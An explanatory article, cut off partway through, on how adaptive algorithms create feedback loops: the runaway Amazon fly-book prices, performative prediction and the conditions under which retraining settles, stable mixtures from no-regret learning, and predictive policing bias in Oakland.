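# Feedback among learning systems: how algorithms that adapt to one another can become unpredictable

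## Learning systems, feedback and the kinds of unpredictability

A learning system is a program that uses data or rewards to set its own parameters or behaviour, and keeps updating them. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, shops use them to set prices, and video sites use them to choose what to show next. Their output affects who gets a loan, what a rival charges and what people watch, and these effects then appear in the data the system learns from next. The system is therefore learning partly from its own effects. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output comes back as part of its input.

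Learning systems are harder to predict when several share an environment, because each is part of what the others adapt to. Computer scientists, economists and mathematicians have worked out, mostly for simple models, when the resulting feedback loops settle, when they cycle and when they cannot be forecast far ahead. Their terms come from machine learning, game theory and the mathematics of systems that change over time.

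### Models, loss and retraining

A model is a formula or program that turns an input into a prediction or decision, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. For example, a navigation company might use a model to predict how long a stretch of road will take to drive. A very crude model has one parameter, the typical time, and always predicts, say, 20 minutes. A better one adds parameters for rain, weekday and traffic. Large language models have billions of parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. It is often the square of the error, so a forecast of 20 minutes for a drive that took 26 has a loss of 36. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over many past cases is low.

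Those past cases are a sample from the data distribution, which is how often each combination of circumstances and outcome occurs. When roadworks begin, the distribution shifts and the old parameters no longer fit. The company then retrains the model: it fits the model again on data gathered since the last version went live. This is a routine repair as long as the cause of the shift lies elsewhere. It is a more delicate business when the model itself caused the shift, as happens when the company's app recommends a fast road, drivers fill it and the road becomes slow. (The rule that links each deployed model to the data that follow from it is the distribution map, which the next section takes up.)

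Many systems adjust their parameters a little after each round of feedback instead of refitting from scratch, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose the drive takes 20 minutes every day, the model's single parameter is an estimate of 24, and each evening the program moves the estimate toward 20 by the learning rate times the gap. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate goes to 22, then 21, then 20.5, and keeps getting closer to 20. With a rate of 2, it alternates between 16 and 24 forever. With a rate of 2.5, it goes to 14, then 29, then 6.5, moving further from 20 each time. The data and target are the same in all three cases, but each step multiplies the gap by one minus the learning rate, so the gap shrinks only if the rate is between 0 and 2.

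### Best responses and resting points

In that example the road did not react to the estimate. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Its basic concept is the best response, the choice that does best for one participant given what the others are doing. Suppose two neighbouring cafés each earn most by charging $2 plus half of the other's price. If the first café charges $8, the second does best at $6. The first then does best at $5, the second at $4.50 and the first at $4.25, and both prices approach $4. Once both cafés charge $4, neither gains by changing its price alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium. It need not be the best outcome, since the cafés might both earn more if they raised their prices together, and the definition does not guarantee that they will ever reach it.

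Whether they find it depends on how the prices move. The state of a system is the information about it now that is needed to work out what comes next. For the cafés, it is the pair of prices. The update rule turns the present state into the next one. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, like $4 and $4. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if a small push makes the system move further and further away, like a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl.

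Some systems never come to rest. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 keeps a room's temperature rising and falling between those values all winter, whether the room started at 10 degrees or 25. A repeating sequence of states that a system approaches from different starting points is called a limit cycle.

The same vocabulary covers programs that learn, but the state then includes more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, distinguishes two cases. If the programs follow fixed strategies, the state consists of their actions and their surroundings, and the strategies are part of the update rule. If the programs learn, their strategies are also part of the state, and the learning algorithm, with settings such as the learning rate, determines how they change.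 Forecasting learning programs therefore requires forecasting both how their strategies will change and what those strategies will produce.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

Feedback can run away without any learning, however, as in a well-known case from Amazon that is simple enough to check by hand. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) recounted how a member of his laboratory went to the site to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. A seller named profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 for one new copy, and a seller named bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95 for the other (Gawker, *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*).

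Eisen reloaded the page the next day and found both copies at nearly $2.8 million. By that evening the dearer one cost $3,536,675.57. He kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

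a rise of nearly 27 per cent, which doubles a price in about three rounds. Starting from the first pair of listed prices, the two rules give this series:

| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as listed) | 1.730 | 2.198 |
| 1 | 2.194 | 2.788 |
| 2 | 2.783 | 3.537 |
| 4 | 4.478 | 5.690 |
| 6 | 7.205 | 9.155 |
| 8 | 11.593 | 14.730 |
| 10 | 18.652 | 23.699 |

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. Applying the two multipliers for ten rounds gives a result that differs from that figure by about $40. Eisen inferred the rules from the listings rather than the sellers' code, but a fit that close leaves little doubt that both multipliers stayed the same throughout. The feedback between the two programs was enough to drive up the price, even though neither program learned anything.

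Each rule works well enough against a rival whose price stays fixed. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other new one. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed its markup to cover the cost of buying the book from someone else. But when the two rules responded to each other, even the program designed to undercut raised its price by 27 per cent a round. Eisen noted that neither program had a built-in check on whether the price made sense.

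The only fixed point of the booksellers' loop is a price of zero, and it is unstable because each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2684. Feedback is amplifying if it enlarges a departure from a fixed point and damping if it shrinks one. The cafés' feedback is damping, because each reply halves the distance from $4 and a full round of two replies cuts it to a quarter. A loop amplifies if the product of the responses around it is above 1 in size, and damps if the product is below 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices rise if bordeebook's multiplier is above about 1.0017, which is almost no markup, and fall towards zero if it is below that.

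On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, evidently because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so the intervention had lowered the prices but left at least bordeebook's pricing rule in place. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. Three days later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger bookseller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

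### Two meanings of "network effects"

The price of the fly book depended less on either program alone than on each program basing its price on the other's. If bordeebook's program had instead followed the cheapest used copy, at a steady $35.54, the same multipliers would have given prices of $45.16 for bordeebook and $45.08 for profnath. Both prices would then have stayed constant, because changing that one connection removes the loop.

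This is a small example of what Hammond and colleagues call "network effects", where the behaviour of the whole depends on who is connected to whom and how strongly. They point out that a component often behaves differently inside a network than it does alone. Their example is the electricity grid, where the power lines most likely to cause a collapse are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. They expect networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI takes over tasks from people, because programs are easy to copy, act quickly and can deal with many kinds of partner.

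In economics, by contrast, a product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone or messaging service does. Both meanings can apply to the same service, because a popular service also ends up with many connections, but a network can be unstable without becoming more valuable to anyone.

### Five reasons why a forecast can fail

People call a collective outcome unpredictable for at least five different reasons.

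A chaotic system follows a fixed rule exactly, but tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts fail. For example, two sticks dropped side by side into a rapid may come out near opposite banks.

A path-dependent process does settle, but where it settles depends on early accidents. For example, the first few people to cross a new lawn flatten some grass, and later walkers follow their line until it becomes a path, which could as easily have formed elsewhere.

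A situation may also have several equilibria, and the incentives don't determine which one the participants reach. When a phone call drops, the two people can reconnect if either one rings back and the other waits, but they may easily both ring or both wait.

At a threshold, a small change in conditions suddenly switches a system to a different kind of behaviour. For example, a motorway carries more and more cars at a good speed until a few extra cars bring traffic to a halt.

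Finally, unpredictability can come simply from not knowing the rules that the other systems follow. A visitor without a timetable cannot predict when the next bus will leave, though the driver can.

Path dependence and multiple equilibria are easy to confuse, since a process can end in different places only if there is more than one place to end. They differ in what a forecaster lacks. Someone who has watched the lawn for the first week can predict the path rather well. The two people on the phone may have no history to go by, and then a convention (whoever called first calls back) helps them more than any amount of data about their preferences. With thresholds, even a long and accurate record from one side of the line may contain little warning of what happens on the other. The learner's road estimate, for example, still settles slowly at a learning rate of 1.9 but diverges at 2.1. Hammond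 and colleagues describe such phase transitions in systems of many programs, where a change as slight as the arrival of new participants can trigger them.

Prices can look random because they are chaotic or because the observer doesn't know the rule that sets them. The fly book's prices were not chaotic. Eisen's first impression was that they "looked random", but a couple of days later he had worked out the rule and could forecast them to the fifth significant digit, and he and his friends were wondering how one might exploit that. An error of $1 in the starting price grows to about $11 after ten rounds, but the price grows in the same proportion, so the forecast stays as accurate in percentage terms. In a chaotic system, his forecasts would eventually have failed even if he had known the full rule, because no measurement of the starting point is perfect.

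Ignorance is sometimes the easiest of the five to cure, but Hammond and colleagues observe that information is a strategic asset, which anyone with selfish interests has reason to protect. A firm, for example, would rather its rivals did not know its pricing rule. Eisen worked out the sellers' rules without their help because there were only two sellers, each used a single fixed multiplier, and the loop repeated about once a day. He expected that a contest among more sellers would be harder to work out. If the sellers' programs also learn, a rule that an observer has worked out may change by the next round.

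## Predictions that change what they predict

Two programs together inflated the fly book's price, but a single learning system can get into a similar loop if people act on its predictions and so change the outcome. The navigation app makes its own forecast wrong when it recommends a fast road and the extra drivers slow that road down. When a bank rates an applicant as risky, it charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make the default it predicted more likely.

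Economists and sociologists had discussed this problem since at least the 1920s, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought it into machine learning theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language. A performative utterance does something instead of describing something. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data or outcome it predicts.

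### The distribution map

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data distribution stays the same whatever model the developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For the crude road model with one parameter, D(20) is the distribution of driving times when the app shows everyone a forecast of 20 minutes, and D(35) is the distribution when the forecast is 35. The times in D(35) are probably shorter, because fewer drivers choose the road. The company does not know the map in advance, and can learn what D(35) looks like only by deploying the forecast of 35 and observing the driving times.

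The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ determines both the predictions and the data that test them, so a model can be good in two senses. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. A developer can deploy one model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the parameters change. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model performs on the data it would produce.

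Machine-learning researchers call any shift in the data distribution concept drift, whatever its cause, and performative shifts are a special case. Perdomo and colleagues consider the narrower case in which the data depend only on the model in use, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. In principle, a company can then test whether its model caused a shift by putting last year's model back and checking whether last year's data return. Real cases often have mixed causes. Perdomo and colleagues took a published table of applications where drift is a known problem and marked those in which the model itself is a likely cause. Fraudsters adapt to fraud detectors, and police patrols deter crime in the places where a program predicted it. Viewers watch what a service recommends, and the service then learns their taste from what they watched.

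Performative prediction overlaps with Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that learns that the number of books at home predicts success at school, and so buys books. The traffic jam is different, because no driver is trying to manipulate the app's forecast. The remedy depends on whether people are trying to manipulate the prediction. The bank could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting the risk of default separately for each interest rate it might charge. Customers who rearrange their finances to lower their predicted risk are harder to deal with, and a later section discusses them.

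### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin. Before each toss the forecaster sees a signal X, which is either +1 or −1, and announces that the probability of heads is ½ + θX. The parameter θ is therefore how much weight the forecaster puts on the signal. The true probability of heads is

½ + μX + εθX,

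where μ is the strength the signal would have anyway and ε is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The first model has θ = 0 and announces 50 per cent every time, so the feedback term is zero and heads comes up in 70 per cent of tosses after a signal of +1. Retraining on those tosses gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the share of heads to 74 per cent, so the next retraining gives 0.24, and the one after that gives 0.248. Each new θ is μ plus ε times the old one, and the sequence tends to the value that this rule leaves unchanged, which is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The model with that value is stable, because it announces 75 per cent after a +1 and heads then comes up 75 per cent of the time.

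It is not the best model, however. A little algebra gives the performative risk for any θ:

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

| θ | Announced chance of heads after +1 | True chance after +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

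The optimal forecaster exaggerates, with announcements nearly seven percentage points too high after a +1. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this gain in predictability outweighs the loss in accuracy.

Retraining cannot find this improvement because each round treats the latest data as fixed. A small increase in θ affects the performative risk in two ways, because it changes both how well the model fits the present data and the data themselves. At θ = 0.25 the first effect is zero, while the second would lower the risk at a rate of 0.1 per unit of θ, but retraining accounts only for the first. If somebody deployed the optimal model and then retrained as usual, θ would fall from 0.333 to 0.267, then to 0.253, and continue towards 0.25.

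The same formulas cover self-defeating forecasts, for which ε is negative. With ε = −0.2, retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, overshooting by less each time as it approaches 0.167. The optimum is 0.143, so the best forecaster here understates the signal.

People other than the forecaster may have no reason to want the optimal model. It does better partly by making people's behaviour easier to predict, and a lender that minimised performative risk might leave its borrowers no better off. A stable model has a different drawback, since the bank's forecasts can be perfectly accurate and still come true partly because of the interest rates it charged.

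### When retraining settles

In the coin example, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.2, so the distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining behaves this way for a broad class of models if three numerical conditions hold.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models have parameters a distance r apart, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εr. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

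The smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the parameters or the data, so the loss cannot have kinks. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as the parameters change.

The strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature the loss can have at any point when plotted against the parameters, so the plot must be a bowl with no flat floor or straight sides.

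If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

The argument starts with two models a distance r apart, each of which is deployed and then retrained on the data that follow. The two sets of data differ by at most εr, so by smoothness the slope of the average loss at any given point differs by at most βεr between them. The second retrained model minimizes the average loss on its own data, where its slope is therefore zero, so on the first model's data the slope at that same point is at most βεr. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, that point must lie within βεr/γ of the minimum on the first model's data, which is the first retrained model. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two. If that factor is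 below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

This is the rule for damping loops from the previous section. A change in the model shifts the data by up to ε times as much, and that shift changes the next model by up to β/γ times as much, so the loop settles if the product of the two factors is below 1. How quickly it settles depends on how far below 1 the product is. With a product of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to reduce the gap to less than 1 per cent of its original size, but with a product of 0.99 it can take 459.

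Weak feedback also keeps stable models close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of an optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. As ε approaches zero, this distance shrinks to zero and the problem becomes ordinary machine learning.

### When a condition fails

None of these conditions can simply be dropped from the theorem. For each one, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the condition fails and retraining never settles. Each case has a single parameter θ and an outcome y that is certain once the model is in place. The values of ε in the second and third rows below are illustrative.

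| What is missing | Loss | Outcome y after deploying θ | Successive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 | εθ | 1, −1, 1, −1, … |
| Smoothness | C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², with C very large | εθ, with ε = 0.1 | 2, −5, 2, −5, … |
| Low sensitivity | (y − θ)² | 1 + εθ, with ε = 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, … |
| A map without jumps | (y − θ)², with θ between 0 and 1 | 1 if θ is below ½, otherwise 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

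In the first case the loss is a straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range, and which end depends on the sign of y. A model at 0.01 makes y slightly positive, so the next model is at −1. That makes y negative, so the one after it is at 1. The swings are just as large however small ε is, so even weak feedback can cause them.

The loss in the second case is curved, but its dominant part reaches its minimum at a sharp corner. The best model is at that corner, which jumps from −5 to 2 when y changes from 0.2 to −0.5.

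The loss in the third case is well-behaved, and retraining fails only because the outcome responds too strongly to the prediction. A stable model exists at θ = −2, but each retraining multiplies θ's distance from it by 1.5. When ε is exactly 1, each retraining adds 1 to θ, so no stable model exists.

The fourth case also has no stable model, because a forecast below ½ always produces an outcome of 1 and any other forecast produces 0. It still has an optimal forecast, exactly ½, which is always off by ½.

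These are worst cases, which somebody built to make retraining fail. A real system may violate a condition and settle anyway.

### A simulated lender

This happened in the simulation that Perdomo and colleagues ran alongside their proofs. They used records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. About 45 per cent had defaulted on a loan. The simulated lender predicted default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

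Applicants could alter three of the features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. The simulation assumed that each applicant wants a low predicted risk but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of any change. The best response is then to shift each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. A high ε means that the penalty for changing one's record is small. These changes did not affect whether an applicant would default.

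Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. Perdomo and colleagues don't state the exact value at which this changes, but they compare the values they tested with the theorem. Their loss had a γ of about 0.054 and a β of at least 2, so the theorem covers only values of ε below about 0.027. Only one of the values they tested, 0.01, was that low.

They also tested repeated gradient descent, in which the lender adjusts the model by one small step after each deployment. None of the test values met the stricter condition that their proof requires for this method, but the runs with small ε still converged. The condition is evidently stronger than necessary, at least for this lender. In a smaller version with only two features, retraining with a low ε settled near the optimum, while retraining with a high ε kept oscillating.

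The simulation used real applicants' records but calculated their responses with an equation. It assumed that every applicant knew the model's weights and reacted to them immediately and in exact proportion. The simulation therefore checks the mathematics but does not estimate how strongly real borrowers respond.

### How strong the effect is in practice

The theorem offers limited reassurance because it assumes that responses are weak and gradual, and the available evidence suggests that real responses are often neither. Many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, as when a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk of a disease is above a certain level. A tiny change in the model can then move a patient across the cutoff and change the outcome abruptly, a kind of jump that the theorem excludes.

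In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which predict each pupil's chance of graduating and offer extra help to those below a cutoff. They cite a 2025 study by Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe for a jump in the likelihood of graduation at the cutoff, with pupils below it doing better than their predictions alone would suggest. Farina and Perdomo don't give the size of the jump, and estimates of this kind depend on the pupils close to the cutoff, who may be few. The example is therefore better evidence that such jumps can occur than of how large they are.

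Online search allows a more direct test of the effect, because an experimenter can change the order of results and see how the clicks change. Ordinary click records can't separate a model's influence from its accuracy, since people click on the top result partly because it is at the top and partly because it is relevant. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran a browser experiment on online search in 2024. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites it as evidence that in real settings a model's influence is "a first-order term" and not a small error that a theory may neglect. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites both the search experiment and the Wisconsin study against the assumption that influence is weak and smooth, which it calls "patently false in practice".

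Such experiments try to measure performative power, the extent to which a platform can change what its users do by changing its algorithm. This power depends on the platform as well as the model, so the same ranking program gives far more of it to a site that everyone uses than to one that people can easily leave.

A jump at a cutoff and a change in clicks are both immediate responses to a single deployment. They show that one link in the loop can be strong, but not whether real loops of this kind settle, cycle or diverge over many rounds of retraining.

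### Stability from a mixture of models

When a model strongly influences the data it predicts, a single stable model is hard to find, and sometimes none exists. According to a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo describe, the search is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, even when the loss is well behaved and the map has no jumps. Informally, this means that no known method is efficient in every case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

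Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A school district, for example, might draw a model for each pupil, and the pupil's school then responds to that model's prediction. The mixture is stable, and the district has no reason to retrain, if no single model would have had a lower average loss over all the pupils and the outcomes that resulted.

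No-regret algorithms, which computer scientists have studied for decades, can produce such a mixture. They are a type of online algorithm, which repeatedly picks a model, sees some data and adjusts the model. An online algorithm's regret is how much worse it did over time than the best single fixed choice in hindsight. In a no-regret algorithm, the regret divided by the number of rounds shrinks towards zero whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an institution runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then draws at random from the T models it has used, the mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T. The result holds for any distribution map, however strong or discontinuous its effects.

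The proof is short because low regret and stability have nearly the same definition. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that the algorithm's own models produced, which is also what it means for the mixture to be stable. The two differ only by sampling error, since each round yields only a sample from the distribution, and these errors average out. The argument works because no-regret algorithms were designed for the worst possible opponent, one who sees the model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to predictions is no harder to deal with.

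The fourth counterexample in the table above shows the difference this makes. Plain retraining alternated between forecasts of 0 and 1, each of them wrong by a full unit. Mixing those two models equally would not help: their average loss is 1, while a constant forecast of ½ would have had a loss of ¼ on the same outcomes. But suppose the forecaster retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest. The best fit is then the average of all past outcomes, and the forecasts run

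0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇, …

The forecasts approach ½, the outcomes are 0 about as often as 1, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better. In this case the mixture is both stable and close to optimal.

Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps also has low regret, so the result covers some of the most common methods in machine learning. It also holds when the data depend on the whole history of models, not just the current one, as when years of recommended playlists have shaped a listener's taste. Farina and Perdomo offer the result as an explanation of why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops.

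### What a stable mixture leaves open

That explanation holds only in a narrow sense of "runaway". A stable mixture removes the incentive to retrain, but it doesn't limit how far the predictions have changed the world, and it may perform poorly. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest performative risk of all.

We can adapt the coin to show how this happens by setting μ to 0, which removes its built-in bias, raising ε to 0.8, and letting θ lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0.5 announces certain heads after a +1, and the announcement itself makes heads come up 90 per cent of the time, for a performative risk of 0.10. Retraining then multiplies θ by 0.8 each round. The forecasts become less confident, the coin becomes fairer, and θ converges smoothly to 0, where the coin is perfectly fair and the risk is 0.25.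 The model at this point is stable, but its risk is the highest in the whole range. Each round corrects an exaggerated forecast, but the coin was predictable only because of the forecast's influence on it, so each correction also makes the coin harder to predict.

The guarantee covers any distribution map, but the standard no-regret algorithms also need a convex loss, meaning one that never curves downwards as the parameters change. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss. Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments shows that for some non-convex losses, every possible mixture misses stability by at least ¼, so no algorithm can extend the guarantee to every loss. One example is a loss of 1 minus the squared error, where forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome always matches the forecast. Every model then has a loss of 1 on the data it produces, but on the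 data from any mixture, moving the forecast to one end of the range would cut the average loss by at least ¼.

Mixtures may also be awkward to use, because two pupils with identical records can get different predictions if the district draws different models for them. One may then get extra help that the other does not. The district has to decide whether that is acceptable, since it isn't a mathematical question.

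### The cost of deploying models

Each round of an online algorithm requires another deployment, and frequent deployments can be impractical. Farina and Perdomo imagine a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a general convex loss, the mixture's distance from exact stability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many deployments.

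Their alternative works by elimination. The developer deploys a model and estimates the average slope of the loss on the data that follow. The developer then uses the slope to rule out part of the remaining parameter space and picks the next model from what is left. When the remaining region is small enough, the developer stops deploying and computes how much weight to put on each model already tried. With d parameters and a tolerance of a, this takes roughly d × log(1/a) deployments. Halving the tolerance adds a number of deployments roughly proportional to d, whereas with the older method it quadruples the total.

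They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. The number of deployments needed grows with the number of parameters. A model with a thousand parameters might need thousands of deployments, which would take many decades at a few dozen a year. The result is practical for small models, or for large ones in which only a few parameters change between deployments.

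The same paper shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can replace a mixture from the elimination method with a single model whose parameters are the weighted average of those in the mixture, and that this model is stable to within the same tolerance. So in the cases where Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee a stable model, the developer can use the mixture just to find such a model, and the final model needs no randomisation.

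### What retraining converges to

None of these results describes the stable model itself. Hardt asks what is in it, and answers for the case where an outcome has two sources. His example is a video platform. How long people watch a video depends partly on its quality, which the platform doesn't control, and partly on the platform's own prediction, because it displays videos with high predictions more prominently. In symbols,

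average watch time = α × quality + β × prediction.

Here β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness above. Hardt calls the first part the stable signal. Retraining replaces each prediction with the average watch time it led to. If β is between 0 and 1, the predictions converge to α/(1 − β) times the quality of the video.

Suppose that clicks on a platform are 90 per cent the result of the display ranking and 10 per cent the result of quality. In Hardt's model, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the influence of the initial predictions still shrinks by a tenth each round, until only quality remains. The first videos to get a high prediction therefore don't stay on top just because they started there. But the initial error fades slowly. About 35 per cent of it is left after ten rounds, and it takes 44 rounds to get below 1 per cent.

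If β is above 1, plain retraining diverges, but the platform can prevent this by adding a term to the loss that penalises large predictions. Machine-learning engineers call this regularisation and use it mainly to stop models from fitting the noise in their data. Here it weakens the feedback, because a penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. The loop therefore settles whenever 1 + δ is greater than β.

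The drawback is that the predictions lose their scale. If α is 1, β is 3 and δ is 6, the predictions settle at a quarter of each video's quality, so a video of quality 8 gets a prediction of 2 and one of quality 4 gets 1. The order is right, but people will watch the better video for 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 minutes, seven times the forecast. As Hardt notes, only the ranking survives. That may be enough for a platform that only needs to sort videos. A bank that needs to know how many borrowers will default would have to undo the distortion, which requires knowing β.

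Even the ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also analyzes the case where it varies, and there the stable predictions may not follow the order of quality. For example, one video might have quality 8 and an audience that ignores the display, while another has quality 6 and a watch time that rises by half a minute for each minute predicted. With α = 1 and no penalty, the prediction for the first settles at 8 and the prediction for the second at 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12, so the worse video ends up on top and stays there. On real platforms, prominence probably matters more for some videos than for others, so the claim that retraining finds quality is best read as a result about the case where feedback is uniform.

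A forecaster inside the loop can also use Hardt's model to measure the feedback. If the response is linear and constant, each change in the predictions is the same multiple of the previous change, and three successive models are enough to find that multiple. In the coin example the first three values of θ are 0, 0.2 and 0.24. The changes are 0.2 and 0.04, so the feedback strength ε is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. Subtracting the effect of feedback from the second value gives μ = 0.2 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.2. From ε and μ the forecaster can calculate the stable point of 0.25 without retraining again, and in this simple case the optimum of 0.333 as well.

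The calculation fails if the environment also changes between rounds for reasons unrelated to the model. A change in the predictions then reflects both the response to the model and these other changes, and three successive models are no longer enough to separate the two.

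## Models trained on data that earlier models shaped

A lender learns whether someone repays only if its model approved the loan, and an employer gets no feedback about the applicants its hiring program rejected. In such cases the model's outputs determine which data its developer collects. A model can also produce the data itself, as when a chatbot's text ends up on web pages that a developer uses to train the next chatbot. Either way, an error can persist after retraining, because the new data may not contain the evidence against it.

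Predictive policing is a much-studied case of a model that determines which data its developer collects. A program estimates where crime is likely, the police department sends patrols there, and what the officers find is added to the records used for the next forecast. According to Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026), police in dozens of US cities use AI tools of this general kind, though no public registry lists them all.

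### Drug arrests in Oakland

Nobody has a complete list of the crimes in a city, so it is hard to tell how far police records misrepresent them. For *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, without relying on those records. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, and varied mainly with how many people lived in a square. But two clusters of largely poor and non-white neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

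Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. It adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in the same place. For every day of 2011, the algorithm used past drug crimes to flag the squares with the highest predicted rates. Police following these predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

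That result involves no feedback, because the algorithm only reproduced a pattern in existing records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed, without measuring it, that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these discoveries to the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then rose further above the rate elsewhere than it did without the extra discoveries.

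Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She and Isaac had chosen drugs because the health survey gave them something to compare police records with, and about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She added that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, because the extra discoveries would have biased the records even if they had started as a fair sample of crime. This is a good defence of the feedback result, but the claim that the original records were biased still depends on the survey. The Markup (2021) noted another limitation, that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police department.

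### Pólya's urn

A process with coloured balls shows how records can drift from the facts when each new record depends on the old ones. An urn contains one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. George Pólya introduced the process in the 1920s to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

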